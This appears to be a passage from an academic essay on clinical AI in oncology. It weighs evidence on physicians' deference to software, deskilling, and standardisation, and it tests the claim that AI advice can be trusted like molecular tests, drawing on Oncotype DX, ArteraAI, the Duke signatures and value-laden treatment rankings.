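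Timing may matter too. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* reports a sign of overreliance in a randomised simulation where physicians received suggestions during the consultation, while they were still forming their own ideas. Having doctors commit to a view before they see the advice may not be enough to prevent this, since physicians in the myeloma experiment did so and most still switched. Hussain and colleagues suggest that designers could instead require doctors to review the model's quality before its predictions appear.

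A good reply to the argument from deference is that human advice has the same effect. In another experiment that Sánchez reviews, researchers gave physicians the same incorrect advice and attributed it either to an AI system or to a human expert. The physicians' accuracy fell by a similar amount whichever source was named. A confident senior colleague at a tumour board can therefore bypass an oncologist's judgement too, and few people conclude that oncologists should stop consulting colleagues. This does not make the danger from software acceptable. Thousands of doctors may use the same program, so one error can recur across many hospitals.

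An observer cannot easily tell whether a doctor has deferred to a recommendation. In the feasibility trial described earlier, clinicians accepted nearly all of CURATE.AI's recommended doses, but they could have done so with or without careful checking. Doctors may not notice their own deference either. In *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, Dreher, Sauer and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 trainee general practitioners in Germany, all of whom used AI. Fourteen said that the decision stays with the physician, while three admitted that the output had sometimes come close to influencing them strongly. One trainee pointed out that noticing a wrong answer takes "a certain amount of knowledge".

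### Loss of skill

Deskilling is the loss of a skill through disuse once a machine performs the task. An oncologist who has lost the skill to judge a case can no longer tell when she should override the software, even if she is free to do so, whereas one who merely defers to it could still have judged the case herself.

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera while software marks possible growths on the screen. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four centres in Poland, comparing colonoscopies done without the software in the three months before the centres introduced it and the three months after. According to Sánchez, the share of procedures in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648). The drop was 6 percentage points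 (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

This is a substantial change in a measure that matters to patients, but the researchers did not assign anyone at random. Once the software was introduced, doctors may have used it for some types of patient and not for others, so the patients they examined without it may have differed from those they examined before. The link remained after statistical adjustment, but the adjustment could not rule out seasonal changes or other trends over such a short period. The study also cannot show whether the doctors had lost skill or were just paying less attention when the software was off.

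A Norwegian trial has since found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using the software. They measured how often a doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more. Among the seven less experienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with the software and was 36.3% after its removal. The first and last rates did not differ significantly after adjustment for differences between patients. The six experienced doctors had rates of 28.3% before, 26.7% with the software and 27.2% after.

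Pedersen and colleagues think a difference in timing could explain the conflict. The Polish doctors were still using the software in other procedures when Budzyń and colleagues measured their unassisted performance, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Any loss of skill might therefore disappear once doctors stop using the software. Doctors who use it most days could still perform worse when they occasionally have to work without it.

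There are other possible explanations. The experienced Norwegian doctors found no more polyps with the software than without it, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose skill. The less experienced ones were learning throughout the study, which lasted about two years for many of them, and their improvement could have hidden a loss. Several performed few procedures in the last phase, one of them only 14. The results for the experienced group are also uncertain enough to allow a fall in the detection rate to about 23%, which would be nearly as large as the Polish one. Six of the 13 doctors had lower rates at the end than at the start, five had higher rates, and two stayed about the same.

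Pedersen and colleagues also discuss a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which detection without the software did not decline after the software was introduced, although doctors could also have improved with practice over that time. The evidence from colonoscopy is therefore mixed. It gives some reason to worry about deskilling but does not establish that deskilling lasts.

There appears to be no comparable evidence for cancer treatment decisions. Sánchez searched for studies of diagnosis and screening, not treatment, and found only the Polish one with direct evidence on skill after exposure to AI. The search was not exhaustive, since it missed the Norwegian trial. The colonoscopy findings are a poor guide to treatment because finding a polyp depends on visual attention, while choosing a treatment means weighing evidence against a patient's circumstances and wishes. Skill in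 choosing treatments might fade more slowly than skill in spotting polyps, or its loss might go unnoticed for longer because the results of a treatment may take years to appear. Researchers could measure any loss by asking oncologists to plan treatment for standard cases without software, once before they start using it and again a year later.

Trainees face the further risk of never acquiring the skill, a concern raised by Dreher and colleagues' interviewees. The same risk could arise with automated radiotherapy planning. The doctors who judged automated plans acceptable trained when people made plans by hand. A doctor who has only seen finished plans might find it harder to spot a bad one, although no one has tested this.

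On the instrumental view of autonomy, the loss of a skill is bad only if patients still need doctors to have it. If a program calculates doses more reliably than people do, patients lose little when oncologists stop calculating them. But oncologists still have to recognise when the recommended dose would be dangerous for a particular patient. Hospitals therefore have the strongest reason to keep doctors practising the judgements they need to override the program sensibly.

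### Standardisation and pressure

Software may also affect autonomy by making doctors' decisions more alike. Bräuner, Bruun and colleagues (2026), in *User perceptions of machine learning models as decision support for colorectal cancer*, studied this in AID-SIM-2, a simulation of 16 tumour boards at four hospitals in Denmark and Norway. The 28 participating clinicians included 19 colorectal surgeons and three oncologists. Each hospital discussed the same 24 real patients, who had already had surgery elsewhere, which produced 96 decisions.

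In half of the meetings, the teams could see the output of AID-SURG, a model that estimates a patient's risk of dying within a year of planned bowel cancer surgery. It sorts patients into four groups, from A (below 1%) to D (above 15%). Each group has a package of measures to prepare patients for the operation, with more intensive help for frailer patients. Bräuner and colleagues report that an earlier study of the model in practice found fewer medical complications, especially among the highest-risk patients.

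Some clinicians feared that the model would lead to too little surgery. A team might decide not to operate on a patient in group D, even though it would have offered surgery without the model. Others worried that doctors would question the model less as they grew used to it. They wanted to be able to disagree with it without repercussions.

One discussion shows how such undertreatment could happen. A woman needed repeated transfusions because her tumour bled continuously. Her low haemoglobin, poor physical condition and other illnesses put her in group D, and many of the team began to doubt whether they should operate. Then a surgeon exclaimed, "But she is bleeding!" Most of the team changed their minds, because removing the tumour would stop the bleeding that was probably making her so weak. Her anaemia had raised the surgical risk in the model, but it was also a reason to operate.

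The model estimates how likely a patient is to die after surgery. It was not designed to estimate whether she would live longer or better without the operation, and surgery may still be her best option when the risk is high. The team nearly made a mistake because it treated a forecast as a recommendation, and one colleague used clinical judgement to correct it.

The simulation did not show that high-risk patients would lose access to surgery. The decisions were hypothetical, and Bräuner and colleagues did not set out to count refusals. The individual decisions they list also give little sign that teams copied the model. Teams chose a different risk group from the model's in 12 of 48 decisions when they could see its choice, compared with 7 of 48 when they could not. When they saw that the model had put a patient in group D, they chose a lower group in 6 of 16 decisions. These numbers are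 too small to prove much, and choosing a risk group is not the same as deciding whether to operate. They do suggest that teams felt free to disagree with the model in a simulation, where disagreeing had no consequences for them.

The same clinicians saw standardisation as the software's main advantage. One said that "depending on who attends the conference, the decisions may be completely different". For one high-risk patient, one hospital proposed removing part of the bowel if the patient was fit enough, another proposed palliative care, a third was undecided between the two, and the fourth proposed radiotherapy. The hospitals used different forms of support for this patient, which may explain some of the variation. But if a patient's treatment depends on which surgeon came to the meeting, reducing that variation limits clinicians' discretion but not the kind of autonomy that Funer and Wiesing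 defend.

Many of the surgeons thought that they already agreed with the model and that their colleagues did not. They hoped that a joint decision based on its risk groups would make it hard for older surgeons to ignore preparation before surgery. So some clinicians wanted the software because of the same pressure that others feared. Whether that pressure is justified depends on what doctors feel pressed to do. Some evidence supports pressing them to prepare frail patients better, since the earlier study found fewer complications, but there would be no such support for pressing them to withhold surgery from patients in group D, because the model does not compare surgery with the alternatives.

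The clinicians' enthusiasm should also be discounted somewhat. The 24 who completed questionnaires rated their likelihood of using the model and its display daily at a median of 6 out of 7. But Bräuner and colleagues had developed the software, and the interviewer had also trained the participants and run the simulations. Only 12 clinicians gave interviews, and the researchers acknowledge that those who took part were generally the most interested. Real meetings would also add pressures missing from a simulation, including lack of time and worries about how a jury would view an override.

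Webb and colleagues found a similar mixture of interest and reservations when they surveyed oesophageal cancer teams in the UK and Ireland. They asked clinicians how likely they would be to use a machine-learning decision support system, from 0 (definitely not) to 100 (definitely yes). The median answer was 75, but only 33 people answered and their scores covered the whole range. Twenty-two described barriers to using one. Some believed that clinicians have better judgement or that software would neglect patients' individuality, while others wanted more transparency and better evidence. Several of these worries relate to autonomy, but Webb and colleagues did not ask whether the software threatened it.

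The survey also complicates the idea that doctors judge independently without software. The clinicians ranked a patient's age ninth among the factors that mattered to them, but age was the third most important factor in a model trained on past decisions at one hospital. This difference may mean that doctors don't fully know what drives their decisions. It doesn't prove that they discriminate by age, since age may stand in for frailty and most respondents worked elsewhere. A program trained on one hospital's decisions could spread that hospital's unexamined habits to others, but it could also reveal those habits, as the model did here, and give doctors a chance to reconsider them.

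It is still unclear whether fear of losing autonomy keeps doctors from using such software. For *Rethinking the Role of AI with Physicians in Oncology*, Verma, Mlynar and colleagues (2023) interviewed seven specialists in cancer imaging and found that their trust depended less on their general attitude to AI than on whether they had been able to contest its results. Seven interviews cannot establish how common this is, but the finding fits what the surgeons in Denmark and Norway wanted. To measure the effect on adoption, researchers would have to ask clinicians how much they fear losing autonomy and then record who goes on to use the software. Some of those who worry most might still use it if they can overrule it.

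## The reply that software can be used like molecular data

Eckardt and colleagues answer the autonomy objection in a few sentences near the end of their review. Their argument has four steps:

1. Oncologists already act on molecular results without being able to follow how the laboratory produced them.
2. They trust these results because the tests have performed reliably over the years.
3. Software may earn a similar level of trust once researchers have broadly tested and validated it.
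4. Oncologists will then most likely use the software as they use molecular and genetic data now, to support a decision they make themselves.

Eckardt and colleagues conclude that the threat to autonomy "can be set aside", but they state the steps leading to that conclusion more tentatively. They introduce the comparison with "it can be argued", call equal trust "conceivable", and describe the assistive use as "far more likely". The last step is a forecast of how people will behave, and they cite no study of clinicians using such software.

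Just before making the comparison, they also concede that software nobody can explain could bring back paternalism, in which doctors decide for patients instead of with them. They cite McDougall (2019), who argued in *Computer Knows Best?* that a program ranking treatments by expected survival imposes that priority on patients who may care more about something else. The comparison with molecular data does not address McDougall's objection, which concerns the patient's autonomy rather than the doctor's.

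The argument also assumes that molecular data do not erode doctors' autonomy. That is reasonable as long as doctors consider whether a result applies to their patient. If they accepted molecular results without thinking, using software in the same way would erode their autonomy further.

### What the cited review says

Eckardt and colleagues cite Nardini's *Machine learning in oncology* (2020) for the claim that molecular tests earned trust through performance. Nardini does compare algorithms with such tests. She accepts that doctors often cannot reconstruct an algorithm's reasoning, but says the difference from existing technology is "one of degree more than of substance", because most non-specialists also find the link between a biomarker and a cancer obscure. In her view, an oncologist can rely on an algorithm's diagnosis if the algorithm has consistently been right.

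Nardini concludes, however, that machine learning in medicine is too young for doctors to take for granted. Gene-expression tests are so standardised that hardly anyone reading a result questions the laboratory's method, but it is still reasonable to ask whether a model learned from biased data or memorised its training cases. For example, if training photographs of skin cancers often include a ruler, a model may learn to treat the ruler as a sign of cancer. Nardini wants doctors to decide case by case whether to trust each program. She also expects accountability to be the hardest problem and suggests sharing liability, while Eckardt and colleagues leave final responsibility with the oncologist.

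Most of Nardini's examples are programs that diagnose a tumour or predict its course. She wrote that reinforcement learning had no application in biomedicine at the time. This was too strong, since Eckardt and colleagues list experimental work applying it to chemotherapy from as early as 2009. But it shows that she was not thinking of programs that learn to choose doses. Eckardt and colleagues extend her comparison to those programs without a separate argument.

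### How a molecular result enters a decision

Before oncologists use a molecular test, its developers should establish three things. The first is analytical validity, which means that the test measures what it is meant to measure and gives the same result when repeated. For an EGFR mutation test, which looks for mutations in a gene that drives some lung cancers, the laboratory checks how often the test detects mutations in samples that have them and how often it reports mutations in samples that don't.

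Clinical validity means that the result is linked to something that matters about the patient, such as prognosis or response to a drug. Clinical utility means that patients do better when doctors use the test than when they don't. A test can have the first two properties and lack the third. For instance, it might accurately predict which tumours will return, but if no treatment changes that outcome, the result may not help the patient live longer or better.

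Experts then grade the evidence linking a particular result to a particular drug. The European Society for Medical Oncology (ESMO) uses a scale that Mateo and colleagues (2018) set out in *A framework to rank genomic alterations as targets for cancer precision medicine*. The top tier contains matches that have improved patients' outcomes in clinical trials, such as EGFR mutations in lung cancer and drugs that block EGFR. A match ranks lower if the drug has worked only in a different cancer with the same mutation, and lower still if the evidence comes only from the laboratory.

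The laboratory's report typically names the mutation, gives experts' confidence that it matters, and lists drugs that might target it. For difficult results, many hospitals hold a molecular tumour board, where molecular pathologists and geneticists discuss the report with the oncologist. An oncologist usually can't check the sequencing herself, but she works with people who can. They can rerun the sample, look at the raw data and explain why they classified a mutation as they did. No one can explain a black box's output in this way, although specialists can still test how often the software is right.

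Eckardt and colleagues also claim that hardly anyone seriously questions molecular results. İlgen, Tolias and colleagues (2026) write in *Responsible Integration of AI in Cancer Genomics* that specialists often question them. Sequencing regularly finds variants whose effect is unknown, and databases sometimes classify the same variant differently. Tumour mutational burden, a count of mutations that doctors use when considering immunotherapy, can differ for the same tumour depending on which genes the laboratory sequences and which software processes the data.

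Specialists have rules for how much weight to give a computer's prediction. Under the guidelines that İlgen and colleagues describe, a prediction that a genetic variant is harmful counts only as supporting evidence, while a validated laboratory experiment can count as strong evidence. Pejaver and colleagues (2022) tested such prediction tools on variants with known effects and found that high scores from some tools deserve more weight than the original rule gave them. This is a good example of good performance justifying trust in software, but that trust was limited to a specific weight for a specific task. Experts in calibrating predictions set that weight, not oncologists who had grown used to the tool.

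Molecular testing has also been less successful than the reply implies. *Realizing the promise of machine learning in precision oncology* (Nittas, Ormond and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews held in 2022 with 17 experts. Most agreed that the clinical utility of genomic testing was not yet established and that most cancer patients did not benefit from it. Only one of the 17 worked mainly in a clinical setting, and the sample was not meant to be representative. But some individual tests are backed by excellent evidence, and one of them already uses an algorithm.

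### A formula that oncologists already use

Oncotype DX is a multigene assay, a laboratory test that combines the activity of several genes into one score by a fixed formula. Oncologists use it for women with early breast cancer whose tumours grow in response to hormones. After surgery, these women take endocrine therapy, which blocks the hormones, and the score helps oncologists decide whether to add chemotherapy.

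The laboratory measures the activity of 21 genes in the tumour. Sixteen are related to cancer, and the other five serve as a reference to correct for differences between samples. Paik and colleagues (2004), in *A Multigene Assay to Predict Recurrence of Tamoxifen-Treated, Node-Negative Breast Cancer*, published the formula:

$$R = 0.47\,H - 0.34\,E + 1.04\,P + 0.10\,I + 0.05\,C - 0.08\,G - 0.07\,B$$

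$H$, $E$, $P$ and $I$ are the combined activity of genes related to the HER2 growth receptor, the oestrogen receptor, cell division and invasion of nearby tissue. $C$, $G$ and $B$ are the activity of three single genes. The laboratory then calculates the recurrence score as 20 × ($R$ − 6.7), limited to between 0 and 100.

Each one-unit increase in measured gene activity corresponds to roughly a doubling. Above a set minimum, doubling the activity of the cell-division genes therefore adds about 21 points to the score (20 × 1.04), while doubling that of the oestrogen-receptor genes subtracts about 7 (20 × 0.34). An oncologist can, in principle, find out why a score is high by looking at the inputs.

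Paik and colleagues chose the genes and weights by studying earlier patients, much as developers train a model. They then fixed the formula and applied it to stored tumour samples from 668 women who had all taken the endocrine drug tamoxifen in an older trial. Within ten years, the cancer had spread to distant organs in 6.8% of women with scores below 18, in 14.3% of those with scores from 18 to 30, and in 30.5% of those with higher scores. These results established the score's clinical validity. A later analysis of another old trial suggested that chemotherapy greatly helped women with high scores and did little for those with low ones, but doctors remained unsure how much it helped the women in between.

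TAILORx, a trial that enrolled 10,273 women, addressed that uncertainty. The researchers moved the boundaries of the middle group down to 11 and 25, to reduce the risk of leaving out chemotherapy for women who needed it. Sparano and colleagues (2018) reported the results in *Adjuvant Chemotherapy Guided by a 21-Gene Expression Assay in Breast Cancer*:

| Score | Women analysed | Treatment | Distant recurrence within nine years |
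|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 | 1,619 | Endocrine therapy alone | about 3% |
| 11–25 | 6,711 | Endocrine therapy, with or without chemotherapy by random assignment | 5.5% without chemotherapy, 5.0% with it |
| 26–100 | 1,389 | Endocrine therapy and chemotherapy | about 13% |

In the middle group, 83.3% of women assigned endocrine therapy alone were alive and free of invasive cancer after nine years, compared with 84.3% of those also assigned chemotherapy. Most of these women could therefore avoid chemotherapy. About 18% of those assigned chemotherapy did not have it, which could have hidden a small benefit, but an analysis based on the treatment women actually received led to a similar conclusion.

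The score alone is not enough to decide every case. Among women aged 50 or younger, chemotherapy reduced distant recurrence by about 1.6 percentage points at scores from 16 to 20, and by about 6.5 points at scores from 21 to 25. A 65-year-old with a score of 22 therefore has reason to skip chemotherapy, while a 45-year-old with the same score has reason to consider it. Sparano and colleagues point out that chemotherapy may have helped the younger women partly by stopping their ovaries from producing hormones, which other drugs can do. An oncologist has to explain this to the patient and find out how she weighs a few percentage points less risk of recurrence against months of side effects.

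Eckardt and colleagues are right that oncologists accept scores that an algorithm computes from data, and Oncotype DX shows that they can do so without giving up their judgement. But the Oncotype DX algorithm fits on one line, and researchers needed 14 years to get from publishing the formula to the main results of the trial. If software is to earn "a similar level of trust", its developers would have to demonstrate this kind of performance.

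### Software that reports a test result

ArteraAI's prostate test is the best current evidence that software can be used like molecular data. It produces an AI-derived biomarker, a score that a machine-learning model computes from images or other data and that doctors receive like a test result. The FDA authorised the prognostic software on 31 July 2025 as a new type of device and placed it in Class II, its category for moderate risk. Doctors are supposed to use the risk estimates alongside other clinical factors, and not to diagnose cancer.

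The developers had an unusually large amount of outcome data. The FDA reports 1,133 distant metastases and 931 deaths from prostate cancer among the patients in the training data. Innolitics' *ArteraAI Prostate* lists nine randomised trials and two other groups of patients among the sources used in the submission. The developers applied the model to these data retrospectively, so the doctors in those trials never saw its scores.

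Artera's related laboratory test, which predicts who benefits from hormone therapy, has stronger evidence for guiding treatment. Spratt and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence Predictive Model for Hormone Therapy Use in Prostate Cancer*, trained the model on four trials and tested it on a fifth, which had randomly assigned 1,594 men to radiotherapy alone or radiotherapy with four months of hormone therapy. The model classified 543 of them as likely to benefit. Hormone therapy lowered the 15-year rate of distant metastasis by 10.5 percentage points in these men and by 0.5 points in the other 1,051.

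If this holds for today's patients, about two thirds of such men could avoid a treatment that would help them very little and that causes hot flushes, fatigue and loss of sexual function. Random assignment makes the comparison fairly convincing, because the men who had hormone therapy did not differ systematically from those who did not. But the men in the fifth trial were treated decades ago, when radiation doses were lower, and several of the researchers worked for Artera. No trial like TAILORx has yet used the score to assign treatment and then followed the patients. The NCCN's citation of the test is therefore a sign that experts accept it, but does not prove its clinical utility.

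The same approach is spreading to other cancers. The FDA cleared ArteraAI Breast on 4 May 2026 after finding it substantially equivalent to a product already on the market. In June, Artera announced a version for prostate cancer that has spread but still responds to hormone treatment. The authorisation of the original prostate software also allows the company to add compatible image scanners without asking the FDA each time (Urology Times, 2025). This is convenient for laboratories, but a different scanner can change the image that the model receives, so the company must check that the scores stay the same.

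ESMO's rules for such tests are meant to keep developers from claiming more than their evidence supports. *ESMO basic requirements for AI-based biomarkers in oncology (EBAI)*, by Aldea, Salto-Tellez and colleagues, reports the consensus of 37 experts after four rounds of discussion and voting. It divides AI-derived biomarkers into classes by what the software does. In class A, the software measures an established biomarker, for example by counting the cells that carry a certain protein. In class B, it estimates a known biomarker indirectly, for example by predicting a mutation from a microscope image, which can help a hospital decide whom to send for the real test. Class C consists of new biomarkers, and ArteraAI's scores belong there because no pathologist measured them before.

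Aldea and colleagues also require developers to state their main objective clearly and to report calibration, meaning how well the predicted risks match what happens. If a model gives 100 men a 20% risk of metastasis, about 20 of them should develop it. Developers must show that the software works across the equipment, image processing and patient groups it is intended for, and doctors must not use it for another type of cancer without evidence. Under these rules, the success of the original prostate test does not count as evidence for the breast cancer version. ESMO says it issued the requirements partly because the field had no agreed guidance on validating such biomarkers or using them safely. This suggests that in 2025 ESMO did not yet consider them securely established in practice.

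### The Duke gene signatures

Molecular data have also misled oncologists, in one case because of errors in the computation. In 2006, Anil Potti, Joseph Nevins and colleagues at Duke University published *Genomic signatures to guide the use of chemotherapeutics*. They had compared gene activity in cancer cells that responded to a drug in the laboratory with that in cells that resisted it. They used the differences to derive a signature for each drug, and reported that these signatures could predict which patients would respond. In 2007, Duke began three trials that used the signatures to choose chemotherapy for patients with lung or breast cancer.

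Doctors at the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas also wanted to use the method and asked two statisticians there, Keith Baggerly and Kevin Coombes, to look into it. The statisticians could not reproduce the results from the published data. In *Deriving chemosensitivity from cell lines* (2009), they showed that an indexing mistake had shifted several gene lists by one row, so the lists named the wrong genes. Some samples appeared more than once. For some drugs, the Duke team seemed to have swapped the labels for sensitive and resistant cells, so the test could have recommended a drug to the patients it was least likely to help.

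Duke suspended the trials in October 2009 and asked outside experts to review the method, but did not give them the latest critique from Baggerly and Coombes. The reviewers approved the method, and the trials resumed in early 2010. That July, the newsletter *The Cancer Letter* reported that Potti had falsely claimed to have been a Rhodes Scholar. Duke suspended the trials again and later ended them, and the team retracted the main papers. By then the trials had enrolled more than 100 patients. In 2015, the US Office of Research Integrity found that Potti had committed research misconduct by using false data.

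This case counts against the claim that oncologists trust molecular tests because they perform reliably. The signatures appeared to perform very well, and leading journals had published the evidence. An oncologist treating patients in one of the trials would have had little chance of noticing the problem, since some patients respond to chemotherapy whichever drug they receive. Outsiders discovered the errors because they had much of the data and spent a long time recalculating the results. Even so, the trials ended permanently only after an unrelated lie on a CV was exposed.

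A defender of the reply could fairly say that the Duke signatures were not the kind of test Eckardt and colleagues have in mind, because they had never been properly validated. But the people involved believed they had been. A doctor therefore needs a way to tell real validation from apparent validation, and she usually has to rely on others for that.

The US Institute of Medicine, which advised the government on health but could not impose rules, investigated at the request of the National Cancer Institute. In *Evolution of Translational Omics* (2012), it recommended a sequence of steps for any test that computes a result from large amounts of molecular data. Researchers should first confirm a candidate test on samples they did not use to develop it, and make their data and code available so that others can check the work. They should then fix every detail of the test, including the computation,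 before they evaluate it in patients. A certified clinical laboratory should establish the test's analytical validity. Researchers should study whether the test helps patients only after these steps, using either stored samples from earlier trials or a new trial, and should not alter the test during the study.

Oncotype DX followed much of this path before the committee described it. The path may be harder for newer software. İlgen and colleagues point out that companies often keep training data, model details and update histories private, so hospitals may be unable to check why a program recommends something or whether it has changed. A language model that its developer updates after validation could drift from the guidelines researchers tested it on. Trust in the earlier version would not automatically extend to the new one, and a doctor might not know that the version had changed.

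### Whether clinicians treat advice as data

The forecast that clinicians will use software's advice as one more piece of evidence can be tested. The closest studies concern sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) rather than cancer, but they are relevant because they involve reinforcement learning and a difficult choice of treatment.

In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023) tested a system called the AI Clinician. Its developers had sorted past intensive-care patients into 750 states and trained the program to choose, every four hours, among 25 combinations of intravenous fluid and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. Twenty-four intensive-care clinicians each thought aloud while deciding on treatment for four past patients, with the program's advice for three of the four. The researchers chose moments when the program's recommendation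 differed from what most doctors had done.

The clinicians fell into four groups. Seven always ignored the advice. Twelve negotiated with it, for example by accepting the fluids but not the vasopressor, or by agreeing with the plan but waiting a few hours to see how the patient responded. Three either followed a recommendation completely or rejected it, depending on how sure they were. Two always accepted at least part of the advice. Clinicians chose the same treatment as the program in about 42% of cases when they saw its advice, compared with 33% when they did not. With so few decisions, that difference is too small to mean much.

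Half of the clinicians therefore behaved roughly as Eckardt and colleagues predict, and did not defer as readily as the physicians in the myeloma experiment. One possible reason is that the sepsis clinicians worked in their own field, often with many years of experience, whereas most of the myeloma participants were trainees.

But seven clinicians gave the advice no weight, and an oncologist who treated every mutation report that way would be practising badly. Ignoring the program may have been sensible in this case, though. Critics had already questioned how its developers evaluated it, and some recommended doses seemed absurdly small to the participants. One compared 75 ml of fluid over four hours to "sprinkling water on her". Eleven clinicians said they would want more bedside information that the program did not have, such as an ultrasound scan or the effect of raising the patient's legs.

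Explanations made the advice seem more useful to the clinicians but did not make them more likely to follow it. Several said they wanted credible evidence that the program improved patients' outcomes, and some suggested a randomised trial. This supports the idea that trust depends on performance. However, Sivaraman and colleagues say that this evidence is hard to obtain, because clinicians won't follow the program until a trial shows that it works, and a trial can't show this unless clinicians follow it.

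Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, looked more closely at how such information changes a doctor's thinking. They observed and interviewed six intensive-care teams, then asked 25 physicians to think aloud about complex sepsis cases using several displays. Some recommended a plan, while others showed a risk estimate, an unusual feature of the case, or what other doctors had done for similar patients.

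Physicians rarely adopted a plan that conflicted with their own first assessment, and when they did, it was because the display had led them to rethink the case. But the displays also influenced them in less obvious ways. For one patient, every display mentioned diuretics, drugs that remove excess fluid. Twelve of the 19 physicians who saw a display considered giving them, compared with one of the six who saw none, though this difference could still be due to chance (exact test, p-value about 0.07). Nine of the twelve went on to give diuretics. In four instances, physicians dropped a plan after learning that few of their colleagues had chosen it.

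In another case, the software helped physicians reach a conclusion it had not suggested. It flagged a patient's history of heart valve disease, a reason to give less fluid. Four of the five physicians who saw the warning spent more time examining her heart function and decided that the old problem had resolved. They felt able to give more fluid, while none of the six physicians without the software gave more than a litre. This is close to the best version of the reply, in which a doctor treats the output as a piece of evidence, checks it against the rest of the record, and exercises more judgement than she would have without it.

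These results partly support the forecast. Clinicians can use software as one source of evidence among several, at least when they are experienced, have time to think and know that researchers are watching. But the software can still shape which treatments they consider. Validation has also not yet produced the trust that Eckardt and colleagues thought conceivable. According to Sivaraman and colleagues, none of the machine-learning systems that recommend sepsis treatments had entered clinical practice by 2026.

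The experts Nittas and colleagues interviewed about oncology also expected software to assist doctors, not decide for them. One warned that it would be very hard to convince a physician of a black-box prediction that goes against clinical intuition, although two thought that people overrate explanations. Nittas and colleagues found little guidance on what a molecular tumour board should do when a model predicts that a patient will benefit from a drug approved for a different cancer. The board could look up the strength of the evidence on ESMO's scale if the suggestion came from a mutation, but it has to decide for itself how much weight to give a model's prediction.

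## Where a treatment recommendation differs from a test result

A laboratory report that a lung tumour has an EGFR mutation describes the tumour. A recommendation to treat the patient with one drug instead of another also depends on which outcomes matter most, which a test does not determine. Eckardt and colleagues' comparison has two other problems. Specialists can explain why an assay works, but nobody can explain why some models do. Clinicians may also use software on patients unlike those in its training data, or the software may change after researchers have tested it.

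### Whose values decide the ranking

McDougall's *Computer knows best?* (2019) starts from shared decision-making, the ideal that doctor and patient choose a treatment together. The best treatment for one patient may not be the best for another with the same disease, because they want different things. Her example is Watson for Oncology, which sorted treatments into green (recommended), amber (to consider) and red (not recommended) and ranked them by disease-free survival. Doctors could look up the side effects, but the patient's priorities did not affect the ranking.

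McDougall objects that such a ranking uses the same values for every patient, and that the screen doesn't show what they are. Doctors and patients may therefore think the top-ranked treatment is simply the right one, when it is the right one for someone who cares most about survival. She fears a return to paternalism, with the computer in the doctor's old role. Patients could still apply their own values to the finished list, but McDougall thinks this comes too late, because they would only be reacting to an order someone else had set.

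Her remedy is value-flexible design, in which the patient's own goals determine the ranking of treatments. She thinks a program designed this way could even improve on current practice, because many doctors do little to adapt treatment to patients' preferences.

Di Nucci, in *Should we be afraid of medical AI?*, replies that McDougall fails to distinguish evidence-based advice from decision-making. He is right that a program that ranks treatments has not yet chosen one. But advice can contain a value judgement that the people making the decision don't notice and so cannot correct for.

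An invented example shows how much can depend on such a judgement. Suppose a program compares two chemotherapy regimens by a score, the percentage of patients alive after two years minus $w$ times the percentage with severe toxicity:

| | Alive after two years | Severe toxicity | Score if $w$ = 0 | Score if $w$ = 0.2 | Score if $w$ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regimen A | 60% | 40% | 60 | 52 | 40 |
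| Regimen B | 52% | 15% | 52 | 49 | 44.5 |

The scores are equal when $w$ = 0.32 (8 ÷ 25), and A scores higher than B when $w$ is below that value. For every 100 patients, A keeps eight more alive but causes severe toxicity in 25 more, or about three for each additional survivor. A patient who badly wants to be alive for a grandchild's birth may accept that trade-off, while one who fears losing her independence may not. Whoever sets $w$ has already made part of this choice for them, and a program that ranks by survival alone in effect sets $w$ to zero.

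Designers can estimate $w$ from past treatment instead of choosing it themselves. Eckardt and colleagues describe methods that infer a reward function from experts' earlier decisions, and they warn that experts disagree. A program built this way would apply the priorities of earlier doctors, which may differ from the patient's.

Language models have no single number corresponding to $w$, but their advice still favours some outcomes over others. Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, gave 12 models and 25 physicians 50 written dilemmas from fields such as palliative care, transplant medicine and psychiatry. Each dilemma had two medically reasonable options that served different values, such as respecting the patient's wishes and preventing harm. In 24 of the dilemmas, at most 70% of the physicians supported the same option. In 82% of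 cases, a typical model gave the same answer at least nine of the ten times it was asked.

This contrast arises partly from comparing one model with a whole panel, since a single physician asked ten times might be just as consistent. Most of the models' priorities fell within the range that Chandak and colleagues found among the physicians, which is a point in favour of using the software. The danger is that one model used in many hospitals would apply the same priorities everywhere, whereas patients of different doctors encounter different priorities and can seek a second opinion.

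Telling the model what the patient wants may not be enough to correct this. Basu (2026), in *The Value Sensitivity Gap*, gave four language models one cancer case and one heart case, and added statements of the patient's values, such as that quality of life mattered more than length of life. The models acknowledged these values every time, but their recommendations shifted by an average of only 0.5 to 1.1 points on a five-point scale of how aggressive the treatment was. The models also differed when the patient stated no preference. In the cancer case, GPT-5.2 then rated its advice at 3 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet at 2.

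Two cases are too few to show how these models behave in general, and the ratings came from the models themselves. Some preferences shouldn't change a recommendation much anyway. But a doctor should not assume that the patient's wishes influenced the advice just because the text mentions them.

A defender of the comparison with molecular data can reply that the software should leave out the ranking. It would report the predicted outcomes of each regimen, as in the first two columns of the table, and the doctor and patient would decide how much each outcome matters.

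Eckardt and colleagues mention multi-objective reinforcement learning, a technique that suits this reply. It keeps the goals separate and looks for Pareto optimal options, meaning that no alternative does better on one goal without doing worse on another. Regimens A and B would both qualify. A third regimen with 50% survival and 20% severe toxicity would not, because B is better on both. The program could therefore drop it without knowing how the patient weighs survival against side effects.

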